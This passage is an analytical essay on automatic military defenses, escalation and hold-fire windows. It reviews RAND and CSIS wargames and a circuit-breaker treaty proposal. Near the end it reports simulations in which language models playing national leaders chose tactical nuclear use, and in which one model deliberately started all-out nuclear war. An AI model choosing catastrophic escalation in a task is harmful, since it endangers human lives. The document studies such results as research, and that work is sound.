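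An air defense is unlikely to start a flash war by itself, because interceptors hit only what flies toward them or nearby. Two missile defenses on opposite sides of a border can stay in automatic mode for years without giving each other anything to shoot at. A loop of escalation requires one side's shots to give the other a target or a reason to retaliate. That can happen when a defense shoots down a foreign aircraft, or when its radar sends the location of a launch directly to guns that return fire.

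Scharre also says a large-scale machine war might be several decades away. He treats today's automatic defenses, which he says countries have had since at least the 1980s, as a narrow exception. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018) imagine such a war happening sooner and without fully autonomous weapons. In their fictional account, American and Chinese leaders authorize a limited nuclear exchange in May 2024, and nobody is sure afterwards what caused it. The story is a useful warning about relying too much on fast advice, but it isn't evidence that such a war is likely.

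The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes a treaty that would build a circuit breaker into military AI. Governments would agree on a measure of escalation, based on factors such as the number of fighters, fronts and kinds of weapon. If it rose too fast, autonomous weapons on all sides would pause or reduce offensive action while their sensors kept working. The Center acknowledges that an aggressor could stay below the trigger and still reach its goals. It suggests measures that also catch subtler aggression, and accepts that defenders might lose some ground in exchange for avoiding a larger war.

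An opponent need not stop firing because a defender pauses. That rules out pausing an interceptor, since the missile keeps coming, but it is a weaker objection to pausing return fire. Suppose two armies each take 155 seconds to answer a salvo, the fastest American standard for a target 10 km away. They could exchange fire almost 12 times an hour. If one army waits ten extra minutes before each reply, the number falls to 4, even if the other still replies as quickly as before. The delay slows the exchange only if the other side is firing in response. If it is carrying out a planned attack, it will keep firing at its own pace, and the army that waits will suffer more salvos before it replies.

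Whether an army can hold its fire during a pause depends on how much of its force will survive. Kahn argued that a country which doesn't fear losing its weapons to a first strike can hold back, and that its enemy will then feel less need to strike early. Similarly, a gun battery that can survive another salvo can wait, but one that expects to lose its guns within minutes will want to fire them now. Dispersing and protecting the guns may therefore do more than a treaty to make a pause possible.

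### What wargames have found

The best-known test of these ideas is a wargame by RAND, an American research institute, which Wong and eight colleagues described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Wong explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the scenario set a dominant China against the United States, Japan and South Korea, with autonomous weapons on all sides. Her team wanted to know whether machine-speed decisions would make a conflict escalate just as quickly.

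Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation published an account of the game's moves. During exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands, Japan and the United States set their ships' missile defenses to full autonomy. China only watched at first, then blockaded one Japanese port with a single destroyer on the advice of its AI, a step the American players didn't understand. After the blockade failed, China sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship and shot down uncrewed aircraft hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China fired missiles at their fleets, caused casualties and declared victory when the ships withdrew.

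RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to unintended escalation. It also found that players changed the level of autonomy to show resolve, as the allies apparently did with their ships' defenses. Using the firing mode as a signal is risky because the automatic setting also raises the chance of a wrong shot when it would do the most harm.

The moves in the game give limited support to the conclusion about speed. The automatic missile defenses caused no incident, and the Japanese and American players decided to sink the submarine because they considered China's behavior unacceptable. Misunderstanding and the low stakes of attacking empty vehicles seem to have mattered at least as much as speed. The game was also played only once, and different players might have made different choices.

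The RAND game's more useful finding for hold-fire windows is RAND's judgment that escalation was least likely when people made the decisions and mostly machines were exposed to attack, and most likely when machines decided and people were exposed. Japan and the United States were closer to the safer arrangement, but according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation they lost the initiative to China. Waiting for a human decision therefore had a disadvantage even in the game that gives the strongest warning against machine speed.

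CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports on a later set of crisis simulations, run in early 2023, that randomly varied how much AI a rival power had. The difference had no observable effect on players' strategies. Comparing conditions gives better evidence about cause than a single game does, but the simulations tested the effect of players' beliefs about a rival's AI, not of weapon speed.

More recent games have used language models as players. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models played leaders in simulated nuclear crises. Claude crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 86 percent of its games but never started an all-out nuclear war. Only Gemini deliberately chose one. Two of GPT-5.2's games also ended in all-out war, but only because the simulation randomly escalated the action it had chosen, in one case a final warning. This rule makes the simulation especially relevant to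 accidental provocation, because an error turned a threat into an attack and left no time to take it back.

League and Dawson (2026) got a different result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* Their AI players avoided war over a border dispute, even when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only after that side was told to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also let the players write their own moves rather than choose from a menu, so they can't tell whether earlier games escalated because of the models, the goals or the menu.

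These results don't show how long a hold-fire window should be, because the players took turns instead of having to act before a missile hit. A game could test different lengths directly by running the same border crisis many times, with a false rocket alarm in some runs, and changing only how long each side must wait before it returns fire.
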